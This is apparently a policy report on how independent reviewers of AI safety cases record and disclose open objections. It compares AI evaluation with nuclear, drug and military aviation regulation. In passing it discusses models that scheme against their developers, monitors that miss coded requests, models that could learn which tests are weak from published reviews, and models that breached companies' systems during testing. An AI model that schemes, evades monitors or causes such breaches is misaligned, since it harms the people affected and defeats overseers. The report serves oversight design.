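OpenAI's rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high would be easiest to apply if the company's own tests went badly, because such results are hard for a company to dismiss. OpenAI doesn't explain in its framework what it would do if only an outsider objected, or if the objection concerned a weak step in an argument.

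### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for slowing down AI development. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the plan's first step was for companies to bring in evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

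Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". If either would do, as that wording suggests, a company could keep this pledge by hiring a compliance auditor, who might never examine whether its models are safe.

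Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further than that minimum. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Six METR employees have the highest tier, with company hardware and office space. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The last row of the table gives Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

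| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval required; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
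| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

These publication terms were hard to get. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

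Redactions can still remove much of what readers need. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks after Anthropic announced their arrangement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could redact anything non-public from this assessment, not just the narrow categories Reuters described, so METR may have done the work on different terms. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

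Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions
- strong tests do not elicit such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable

These are much like the sub-claims of a safety case, and OpenAI says its first outside assessments complement its own safety cases. The assessments cover training and internal use, and OpenAI's September proposal on safety cases for training runs covers at least the training, so neither covers the decision to release a model to the public.

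One of Apollo's terms could weaken its reports. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an employee gave Apollo a warning, the public might then learn only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something, not what the warning was.

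Thezvi thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Thezvi concedes that the arrangement may well satisfy the White House accord, the commitment OpenAI cites.

Critics also question how independent the evaluators are, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. Anthropic's other partners include Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, but committing that much money gives it a reason to avoid a serious quarrel. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled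 way of paying for them.

Even a well-funded and independent evaluator needs something definite to check. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo's four claims are a modest improvement, since each is specific enough that Apollo could find it false.

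### Promises that the companies can rewrite

Anthropic's earlier policy went much further. It promised that the company would stop training any model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

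The reaction was partly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's positions on AI legislation, included the lost commitments in a longer list of complaints. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Amodei replied directly and at length with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its delay of the model Mythos. thezvi agreed that the company had sacrificed a good deal in making such decisions.

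*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, offers another defence, which is that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of bad faith, but it doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know whether a developer will keep a promise when a launch is at stake.

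Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it alone has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its rivals at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. An outside objection could matter in both, because it bears on how strong Anthropic's argument or safeguards are. But the first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

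Anthropic can change its policy quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company can publish it on the day it takes effect. Anthropic made four revisions between April and July 2026. One gave the Trust its powers over outside review. Another clarified that the research threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic has a fair argument for this definition, since a steady trend may just continue, but the revision also makes outside review compulsory in fewer circumstances.

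About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. State regulators may have less to enforce, because Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Calvin complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" was weaker than the main policy and had no binding provisions on internal use. OpenAI likewise wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A state that holds a developer to its compliance framework could find very little in it about outside reviewers.

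### Who can halt a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together, and the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. Otherwise, the board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

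The Trust also has indirect power through the directors it appoints, but it could lose this. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they act unanimously and with a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the Trust and neutralise its control.

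Legal experts also told NPR that the commercial demands on a public company could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion. In a speech that day, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Under the current policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that judgment.

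## How do regulators of nuclear plants, medicines and aircraft treat open concerns?

Anthropic's leaders decide whether they have answered a reviewer's objection. In nuclear power and medicine, a regulator decides, and the applicant can't build the plant or sell the drug until the regulator is satisfied. Regulators differ in how they treat a concern that is serious but probably fixable. Britain's nuclear regulator can accept a reactor design provisionally and list what is still wrong with it, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withholds approval. In military aviation, the loss of a British aircraft in 2006 showed that listing open concerns doesn't make an aircraft safer if the people in charge don't read the list.

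### How Britain grades concerns about a reactor

A company that wants to sell a new reactor design in Great Britain can ask for a Generic Design Assessment (GDA), in which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the design before anyone applies it to a particular site. The company pays ONR's costs for the assessment, which normally takes about four years according to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024). ONR and the company spend the first year agreeing what the assessment will cover and where the company's documents fall short. ONR spends the second year looking for "showstoppers" and the last two examining samples of the safety case in detail.

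The assessment is voluntary and its result isn't legally binding. A company could apply for a site licence without it, but ONR might then find a fault after the company had bought expensive equipment or poured concrete.

ONR sorts its concerns under six labels:

| Label | When ONR uses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory query | ONR wants clarification or more information, and nothing need be wrong | The company answers |
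| Regulatory observation | ONR sees a possible shortfall | The company submits a plan and does new work |
| Regulatory issue | ONR sees a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance | The company submits a plan and does new work |
| GDA issue | A significant but resolvable concern is still open when the planned assessment ends | The company must resolve it before ONR will consider allowing safety-related construction |
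| Assessment finding | The general case is good enough, but ONR will need more evidence later | The plant's operator resolves it during detailed design, construction or testing |
| Minor shortfall | The concern doesn't undermine ONR's confidence in the design | ONR requires no specific action |

An ONR query can become an observation or an issue if the company answers it poorly. METR's severity grades describe how much an objection affects METR's confidence in the conclusion. Most of ONR's labels also establish who must act and which step must wait.

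When the assessment ends, ONR can accept the design, accept it on an interim basis or decline to accept it. It grants interim acceptance only if it is largely satisfied and the company has a credible plan, with dates, for resolving each GDA issue. A company that disagrees can complain up ONR's management chain to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, and then request a formal review of how ONR reached its decision. ONR publishes its observations, issues and assessment reports after removing commercial and security information.

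Interim acceptance was partly a response to a deadline. According to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing*, the government wanted the first assessments finished by mid-2011, mainly for energy security. About halfway through, it became clear that some technical questions would take longer. Interim acceptance let ONR issue a decision near the deadline without claiming to have settled everything.

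### Two designs with open issues

Two designs received interim acceptance in December 2011: the UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva, and the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse.

*Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (Allars, 2011) listed 31 GDA issues, each with its own reference number. Allars, the ONR director responsible, told the companies that ONR didn't intend to allow safety-related construction of the "nuclear island", the part of the plant that contains the reactor, until they had resolved all 31.

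Several of these issues would look familiar to a reviewer of AI safety cases. One was called "Claims, Arguments, Evidence Trail". Another, "Inadequate Substantiation of Human Based Safety Claims", is similar to the DeepMind reviewers' complaint that the company had barely supported its premise about human oversight. A third required plans to act on the lessons of the Fukushima accident, which had happened nine months before the interim acceptance.

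ONR's *Closure of GDA Issue* (2012) concerns the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. In July 2011, ONR publicly objected that the companies hadn't yet justified how the containment would behave in accidents more severe than it was designed for. ONR closed the issue 14 months later.

| | UK EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| GDA issues | 31 | 51 |
| First issue closed | 28 March 2012 | 14 October 2016 |
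| Last issue closed | 7 December 2012 | 21 March 2017 |
| Final acceptance | 13 December 2012 | 24 March 2017 |
| Regulator's cost after interim acceptance | £7.5 million | About £11.5 million |

The UK EPR closure dates and the £7.5 million come from the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and the AP1000 figures come from ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017). The AP1000's five-year wait was mostly for commercial reasons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse AP1000 completes GDA process in the UK* reported that Westinghouse stopped work until it had a British project to sell to. Once work resumed, ONR needed almost three years, during which it held around 1,020 meetings with Westinghouse, or about 20 for each open issue.

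The work changed the UK EPR's design as well as the documents. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) counts 82 design changes over the whole assessment and says that a significant number resulted from the companies' answers to the 31 issues. This is good evidence that a regulator can get a company to change a product by withholding permission for the next step. It doesn't show that the changes prevented accidents, because neither design has yet operated in Britain.

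The speed of the final closures also makes it unclear how thoroughly ONR checked the last answers. ONR's *Closure confirmed of four more issues on reactor design* (2012) shows that 18 of the UK EPR's issues were still open that November, and ONR closed them all by 7 December. It closed all 51 AP1000 issues in about the last five months of a three-year effort.

There are innocent explanations for the timing of these closures. ONR didn't formally close an AP1000 issue until it had approved the final assessment report, by which time most of the work was done. The UK EPR's last open issue, according to ONR's *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design* (2012), required a consolidated final submission, which the companies could hardly complete before they had answered the rest. The inspector in charge of each AP1000 issue also had to defend closing it before a panel of managers, which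 is a useful check, although the panel was also part of ONR.

The open issues didn't stop ONR from granting a site licence for two UK EPRs at Hinkley Point C in Somerset on 26 November 2012, when at least one was still unresolved. With this licence, the company could prepare the site and negotiate contracts, but it couldn't build the reactors or even pour the first structural concrete for any building that mattered to nuclear safety.

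### The 708 findings that remained

When ONR finally accepted the AP1000, no GDA issues were open, but the design had 708 assessment findings and 27 minor shortfalls. Critics think ONR uses the "finding" label to put off awkward questions. The opinion piece *Hinkley C*, in The Ecologist, argues that regulators introduced assessment findings to keep the UK EPR on schedule, letting concerns important to safety pass through the assessment unresolved.

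The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can reasonably leave some concerns open, because some evidence can't exist until an operator has chosen its equipment, staffed the plant or begun to test it. But ONR also leaves a concern open when resolving it would need more design detail than it can "reasonably" expect at this stage, and a regulator in a hurry could interpret that very broadly. Outsiders can at least use the published list of open concerns to check whether ONR has done so.

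ONR has also loosened the deadlines for findings. After the UK EPR assessment, it set 17 points in the construction schedule by which the operator had to resolve particular findings. The operator was working to four milestones of its own, and ONR later called the mismatch "unhelpful". For the AP1000, ONR left the target dates to the operator, who would discuss them with ONR when agreeing the construction schedule. This is more practical, but it makes it easier for the operator to delay resolving findings.

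The British government now thinks nuclear regulation as a whole is too slow. A taskforce found that the system favoured process over safe outcomes, according to the government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. Ministers want to complete their reforms by the end of 2027. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported in September that ONR and the Environment Agency had told ministers how they would speed up licensing. The regulators plan to cut design reviews from three or four years to about two, according to UA.News' *UK plans to update nuclear rules by 2027*, which relays another outlet's report.

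### Open items and dissent at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) records open concerns in a draft of its safety evaluation. Before writing the draft, its staff send the applicant requests for additional information, which set out what they need to know to reach a finding on safety. In the six-phase procedure that the NRC has used for new reactor designs, the draft is called a "safety evaluation report with open items", and each open item is a question that the staff haven't been able to settle.

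The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts separate from the staff, reviews the draft with the open items still in it. The staff and the applicant then work through those items until the staff can write a version with none, which the committee also reviews before the staff issue the final evaluation. The committee therefore sees what worried the staff and can later judge whether the answers were good enough.

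The NRC uses another label, "confirmatory item", when the staff and the applicant have agreed on a solution but the staff haven't yet verified it in the application. METR could have used such a label to keep the miscounted survey answer on its list until it had seen Anthropic's correction.

The NRC also has procedures for disagreement among its own reviewers. An employee can take a concern to any manager under an open-door policy. An employee who disagrees with a document the agency is still preparing can file a "non-concurrence", and managers must respond in writing. Once the agency has taken a position, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel examines it, a senior official decides, and the employee can appeal.

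In 2010 John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, used the first of these formal procedures to object that part of the AP1000's shield building, the outer structure around the reactor's containment, was too brittle. His managers and the advisory committee considered the objection and disagreed, and the NRC approved the amended design in December 2011. ONR raised only two regulatory issues on the AP1000, and one was about Westinghouse's civil engineering methods. Ma and ONR may have had different faults in mind, but anyone who had read Ma's dissent would have known to examine this general area of the design.

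Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the later procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant shouldn't operate until its owner showed it could withstand shaking from recently studied faults nearby. The NRC rejected his view and then, in September 2014, his appeal, and the plant kept running throughout.

Neither engineer could stop the decision he opposed, but each got a reasoned reply, and the public could eventually read the disagreement. Most outside reviews of AI models give a single verdict for the whole team, so a reader can't tell whether any member disagreed.

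### What drug companies left out

When the FDA decides it can't approve a new drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter". The letter generally has to describe the specific deficiencies the FDA has found and, where possible, recommend how to fix them. The company can do the extra work and apply again, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. The FDA approves some drugs on condition that the company runs further studies, but only when it has decided that the remaining questions don't block approval.

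Until 2025, the FDA usually kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients depended on the company's own announcement, if it made one. Some drug companies opposed disclosure because they thought it would help their competitors. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, had to publish its reasons for rejecting a drug (Clinical Research News, *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, 2015).

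FDA researchers were able to compare the two. Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, published in the medical journal The BMJ, examined all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 were for conventional drugs and 13 for biological products. The researchers divided each letter and each press release into separate statements and counted how many of the FDA's statements the company had repeated. RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency* and PharmaTimes' *Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds* report the main figures:

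| What the FDA told the companies | How much the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| 687 statements in total | 93 (14%) |
| 191 statements about whether the drug worked | 30 (16%) |
| 150 statements about safety | 22 (15%) |
| 32 requests for a new clinical trial | 59% |
| 7 reports of higher death rates among treated patients | 1 |

Companies announced nothing about 18% of the letters, and for another 21% they issued press releases that matched none of the FDA's statements. The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company in nearly four out of ten cases. Doshi (2015), in *The many problems of the research enterprise*, added that no company had released the letter itself.

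The 14% figure gives a small query about manufacturing the same weight as a doubt about whether the drug works, and nobody would expect a press release to repeat every query. PharmaTimes wrongly took the figure to mean that 14% of the announcements fully matched the letters. The researchers worked for the FDA, and the letters were secret, so outsiders couldn't check how they had matched statements in the letters to the announcements. The lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, presented the study as a step in an FDA campaign to release the letters.

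Those doubts don't explain away the last two rows. A request for a new trial can delay a drug for years, and a higher death rate is a serious concern, though seven letters are very few.

Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the statements in the drug companies' press releases were typically accurate but incomplete, so a rule against false statements wouldn't have caught most of what the companies did. The American AI laws, which rely on developers' own summaries, have the same weakness.

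In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 past letters, mostly for products it had since approved. That September it published 89 more, including some for products it hadn't approved, and said it would release new letters soon after sending them. It still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the letters. Companies can now expect readers to compare their announcements with the FDA's letters, and repeating the 2015 study could show whether announcements have become more complete.

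### The hazards nobody closed on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The fuel system and the duct had been dangerously close together for decades.

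The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 and had identified this fire hazard. It did the work for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The two groups overlap, and the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems recommended only further work.

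Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems knew how much it had left undone and deliberately didn't tell its customer. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the work was finished. Neither the Ministry's team nor QinetiQ read the reports carefully enough to discover that it wasn't, and the team signed off the work with QinetiQ's support. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire hazard "tolerable", on grounds Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate.

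Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations and named individuals in each. He thought the underlying fault was a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. He concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

This is only one accident, and an investigator who already knows which hazard proved fatal can see the warning more easily than people could at the time. But people could see beforehand that a large share of the hazards were still open, and that should have stopped anyone from signing.

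METR also relied partly on a clean record in use when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, but it said openly that the written argument was inadequate. If QinetiQ had said the same about the Nimrod's written safety argument, the Ministry's team would have found it much harder to sign it off.

The Ministry operated the aircraft, was BAE Systems' customer and also decided whether the aircraft was fit to fly. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator for military airworthiness, and the Ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Most AI developers combine similar roles today.

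### What carries over to AI

Much of the record-keeping would work for AI without any change in the technology. A reviewer can number each concern, keep it on the list until someone has verified the fix, and keep a record of a colleague's dissent. AI developers also tend to release models in stages, so a regulator could allow narrower access while holding back wide access, much as ONR let work start at Hinkley Point C but not nuclear construction.

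AI regulators would find it harder to copy ONR's final acceptance. ONR assesses one fixed version of a design, and its acceptance lasts ten years. It also promises not to reopen what it has already assessed unless something changes. Even for reactors, ONR warns that a long pause in the assessment causes problems, because the company keeps altering the design and standards change. A frontier developer may replace its model before a review as long as ONR's has properly begun. Users also find new ways to get more out of a model after its release, so a promise not to reopen the assessment would be unwise.

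Some concerns would outlast the model that prompted them. A test score for Gemini 2.5 Pro means little for its successor, but DeepMind's argument fails for both models if severe harm doesn't require stealth. A regulator could carry that kind of objection from one safety case to the next, so the developer couldn't escape it by releasing a new version.

ONR spent 29,000 working days reviewing the AP1000, while the review of DeepMind's safety case took about 80. A nuclear company can spend a year closing issues because the plant will take many years to build and should run for decades, but a year might be longer than an AI model's whole commercial life. Short timetables are partly the industry's choice, and a law could lengthen them, but no regulator could review several new models a year the way ONR reviewed two reactors.

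AI's lack of agreed standards is probably the most serious gap. ONR judges a reactor against published principles that it has checked against international ones. British law also requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. When the FDA asks for another trial, the agency and the company both have a fair idea of what a good one would look like. ONR can grant interim acceptance only if it judges that every open issue can be resolved. Nobody can make that judgement with much confidence when the issue is whether an AI model is hiding its goals, because researchers don't agree on what evidence would settle the question. Interim acceptance of an AI model could therefore leave a regulator with a list of concerns that nobody knows how to resolve.

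Nuclear security is in some ways a closer comparison for AI than reactor safety. ONR recognises that an intelligent attacker plans ahead, and that nobody can put a number on this threat as they can for many equipment failures. It judges a company's security arrangements against a separate set of principles, without applying its usual test of reasonable cost. So a regulator can make decisions about a deliberate adversary without knowing the probability of an attack. But the British government tells ONR what threat to assume, and no government has yet written an equivalent description of what a scheming model might attempt.

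AI also differs in when the danger begins. A reactor can't release radiation from its core before the operator loads the fuel, and an unapproved drug mostly endangers the people in its trials, so permission to build or sell comes before most of the risk. An AI model can do damage while the developer is still testing it, as Anthropic found when its models breached three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A regulator who could act only at public release could not have prevented those breaches.

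## What should reviewers have to state, to whom, and in what form?

ONR numbers its open concerns about a reactor, and the FDA now publishes its letters to drug companies, but no law yet requires reviewers of AI safety cases to list the objections that remain open. Reviewers should have to give the full list to the developer and the regulator, and the public should get a shorter version that marks what was left out.

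### Why silence is hard to interpret

Suppose a published review doesn't mention whether a developer's hacking tests were realistic. The reviewer may have checked the tests and found them realistic, never looked at them, or objected and then dropped the objection after arguing with the developer. A reader should trust the model much more in the first case than in the other two, but the published text is the same in all three.

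The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case removed some of this ambiguity with a short list. At the start of the project, each of the six wrote down their doubts about the case. At the end they went back to those notes and, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found four significant points that nobody had developed further:

- DeepMind had considered whether its model was able to scheme, but not whether it was inclined to.
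- It had treated this ability as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.
- A model wouldn't need stealth if the monitoring was ineffective.
- DeepMind seemed to mix an argument that the model was incapable of harm with an argument that people could control it.

The team printed these points in an appendix. Otherwise, readers could easily have assumed that six specialists had looked into them and been satisfied.

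METR did something similar when it published both versions of its May review, which kept the miscounted survey answer in view.

Open objections are also useful to companies that build on someone else's model. Barrett and colleagues chose to study scheming at RobotCorp, their fictional robot maker, because DeepMind's safety case and the outside review of it were available and gave them a list of known weaknesses to start from. They say that a real company in RobotCorp's position would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, and that frontier developers don't currently make these available. Such a company would need the open objections at least as much as the safety case's argument, because it would have to design its own safeguards to address them.

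### Four objections to a duty to disclose

Publishing an objection could help attackers. If a reviewer writes that a developer's monitor misses requests written in a certain code, anyone who reads the review learns how to get past the monitor. Barrett and colleagues count attacks on the assurance process itself as a possible route to harm. Published reviews could also help a model that schemes. Developers train models partly on public text, so a later model could learn from the reviews which tests the reviewers considered weak.

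Most of the objections that outside reviewers have published so far aren't like this. Learning that a survey had only 16 participants, or that a faulty update can crash millions of computers without any stealth, doesn't make anyone more dangerous. Security is therefore a good reason to keep particular details from the public, but not from a regulator that can store them safely, and it doesn't justify hiding that an objection exists.

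A duty to disclose could also deter developers from sharing their safety cases. The DeepMind reviewers raise this risk and say they tried to reduce it by keeping their criticism constructive and grounded in evidence. DeepMind had published more of its reasoning than most companies do, which gave critics more to criticize. The reviewers guessed that its motives for publishing may have included setting an industry standard, showing a safety-conscious culture and heading off regulation. A company with motives like these might well stop publishing if reviewers responded to each safety case with a long list of faults.

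This worry is serious for as long as publication is voluntary. Anthropic's record is mildly reassuring, since it went back to METR for more reviews after METR published its first criticisms, but that is one company, and it could have vetoed at least two of the later reviews. A law could avoid most of the problem by requiring developers to submit both the safety case and the objections, so that they couldn't escape criticism by keeping quiet. A weaker rule would require developers to release the reviewer's list only when they mention an outside review in public. Developers could get around that rule by mentioning only the reviews that went well, so they would also have to disclose every review they commissioned.

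Reviewers who fear blame for missing a fault might also write down every small doubt, which could make the few serious ones hard to find. Lists can grow long even without this motive, as with ONR's 708 findings on the AP1000. The DeepMind reviewers objected that one of the safety case's main premises was false, but they also recorded breaches of the conventions for laying out such a case, and a hurried reader might give the two equal weight.

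One remedy is to make a serious entry take some effort, by requiring the reviewer to grade it, explain it and describe the evidence that would settle it. Anything that doesn't merit this effort could go in a separate list of minor remarks, which the developer could read without having to reply. The reviewer should be allowed to answer that no known evidence would settle the matter, because this is true of some of the most important doubts about AI. Otherwise the rule would screen out deep objections along with trivial ones.

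The fourth objection is legal. A developer might sue a reviewer for breaching confidentiality or damaging the developer's reputation, and someone harmed by the model might use a written objection to show that the developer knew of the danger. Lawyers could then advise reviewers to raise their most serious concerns by telephone instead of in writing.

Legislators could shield statements that reviewers make in good faith as part of a required review. Illinois already protects employees who report dangers, but not outside reviewers. Some legal exposure for the developer is desirable, because a company that ignored a clear warning shouldn't be able to plead ignorance. But it would be unfair to count a long list of objections against a company simply for being long, because a company that invited a thorough review would then look worse in court than one that invited none. Legislators could provide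 that an objection isn't in itself proof of fault, and leave the court to consider the facts behind it and what the developer did about them.

### A full record and a public summary

None of these objections justifies secrecy towards the regulator, and only some of them justify secrecy towards the public. This suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What they would receive |
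|---|---|
| The regulator, and whoever decides on release at the developer | Every entry in full, with the evidence and the replies |
| Other outside reviewers whom the regulator trusts | The restricted evidence they need, under controlled access |
| Companies building on the model | The entries that affect their use, in confidence if necessary |
| The public | The number, general subject, severity grade and status of every entry, with a note wherever something is missing |

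When a developer has to restrict some of its evidence, the DeepMind reviewers want it to state that the evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outsiders see it under controlled access. They would require more access for more critical decisions. The same approach would work for objections. A public entry might read: "Concern 14, significant, open. A weakness in a safeguard against misuse. The regulator has the details." This would let the public know that a significant problem remains while revealing very little to an attacker.

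The reviewer should write the public summary, because the developer would be tempted to leave things out. Drug companies' press releases repeated only 14% of what the FDA had told them, though most contained nothing false. The developer could ask to keep particular passages confidential, and the reviewer would then say whether those passages matter to the conclusion, as METR does with Anthropic's redactions. If the two disagreed about a passage, the regulator would decide. Each entry would keep its number in the public version, so readers would notice if one were missing.

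Some of the restricted material could become public later. *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) proposes a way to do this for models and their safety tests. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that outsiders can't confirm that the model a company tested is the one people are using. Customers who use "Model 4.5" today may get a different model under the same name tomorrow.

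Under Tang's plan, the developer first publishes a hash of each version it deploys. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The developer then runs its safety tests inside protected hardware that keeps a complete record nobody can alter. Finally, it places an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be revealed on a schedule fixed in advance, for instance once public models have surpassed it on every tracked risk. Anyone could then check the hash and the test record against the model.

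A regulator could use the same idea for a confidential objection, although Tang doesn't suggest this. The reviewer would publish a hash of the full text at once and the text itself later, perhaps after the developer had fixed the weakness. Readers could then confirm that nobody had softened the wording, but they couldn't tell whether the reviewer had left anything out of the original.

This arrangement depends on somebody reading the full record. The Nimrod's safety case listed about 40% of its hazards as open, and the people responsible signed it off anyway. The person who approves a release should therefore have to acknowledge each serious open entry in writing. The acknowledgment could go in the "residual-incomprehension register" of the Personal Understanding Statement that Barrett and colleagues designed. If an executive writes there, "I don't understand concern 14, and my decision doesn't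 depend on it", a regulator can question that claim.

### Forming a view before reading the developer's

Reviewers who begin with the developer's argument tend to overlook dangers it leaves out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore recommends that they first make some judgements of their own, including how the model might cause harm, how strong the evidence is, how much risk remains and which parts of the argument are weakest. They should then compare their answers with the developer's and work out what any differences imply.

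DeepMind had considered three threats, in which a scheming model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers also considered how today's model might weaken the company's defences in ways a later model could exploit. This could happen without any scheming, if staff gradually came to rely too much on AI. The reviewers also thought that unreliability alone could cause severe harm.

They had already read DeepMind's paper when they did this analysis, so it isn't a clean test of their advice. But the analysis does show that reviewers can find dangers the developer's account doesn't cover if they set aside time to look.

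The order matters for standards of evidence too, because a reviewer who judges how critical a system is before seeing any test results will find it harder to lower the standard afterwards to fit them. The reviewers judged how critical DeepMind's system was from three factors that car engineers use: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people would be to it, and how well anyone could control the situation. They concluded that the system called for rigorous safety engineering.

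The developer could first give the reviewers only a description of the model, its tools, its users and its safeguards. The reviewers would spend a few days writing a dated first view, which would go into the record unaltered, and would then receive the safety case. In a 30-day review, this would noticeably reduce the time left to examine the safety case, and some of the first worries will be naive because the developer knows the system far better. But if a worry in the first view is missing from the final report, a reader can ask what happened to it, and the reviewer should be able to point to the evidence that resolved it.

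The final report also needs to list the parts that nobody examined and give a reason for each. The reviewers may have lacked access or time, the matter may have been outside their remit, or the work may have been pointless at that stage. For example, the DeepMind reviewers didn't assess how much confidence the top-level claim deserved, because the argument beneath it still had unresolved defeaters. The list would be especially useful when a developer divides a report among several reviewers, as Anthropic's policy allows, because each may assume that someone else is checking how the sections fit together.

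### Who has to speak

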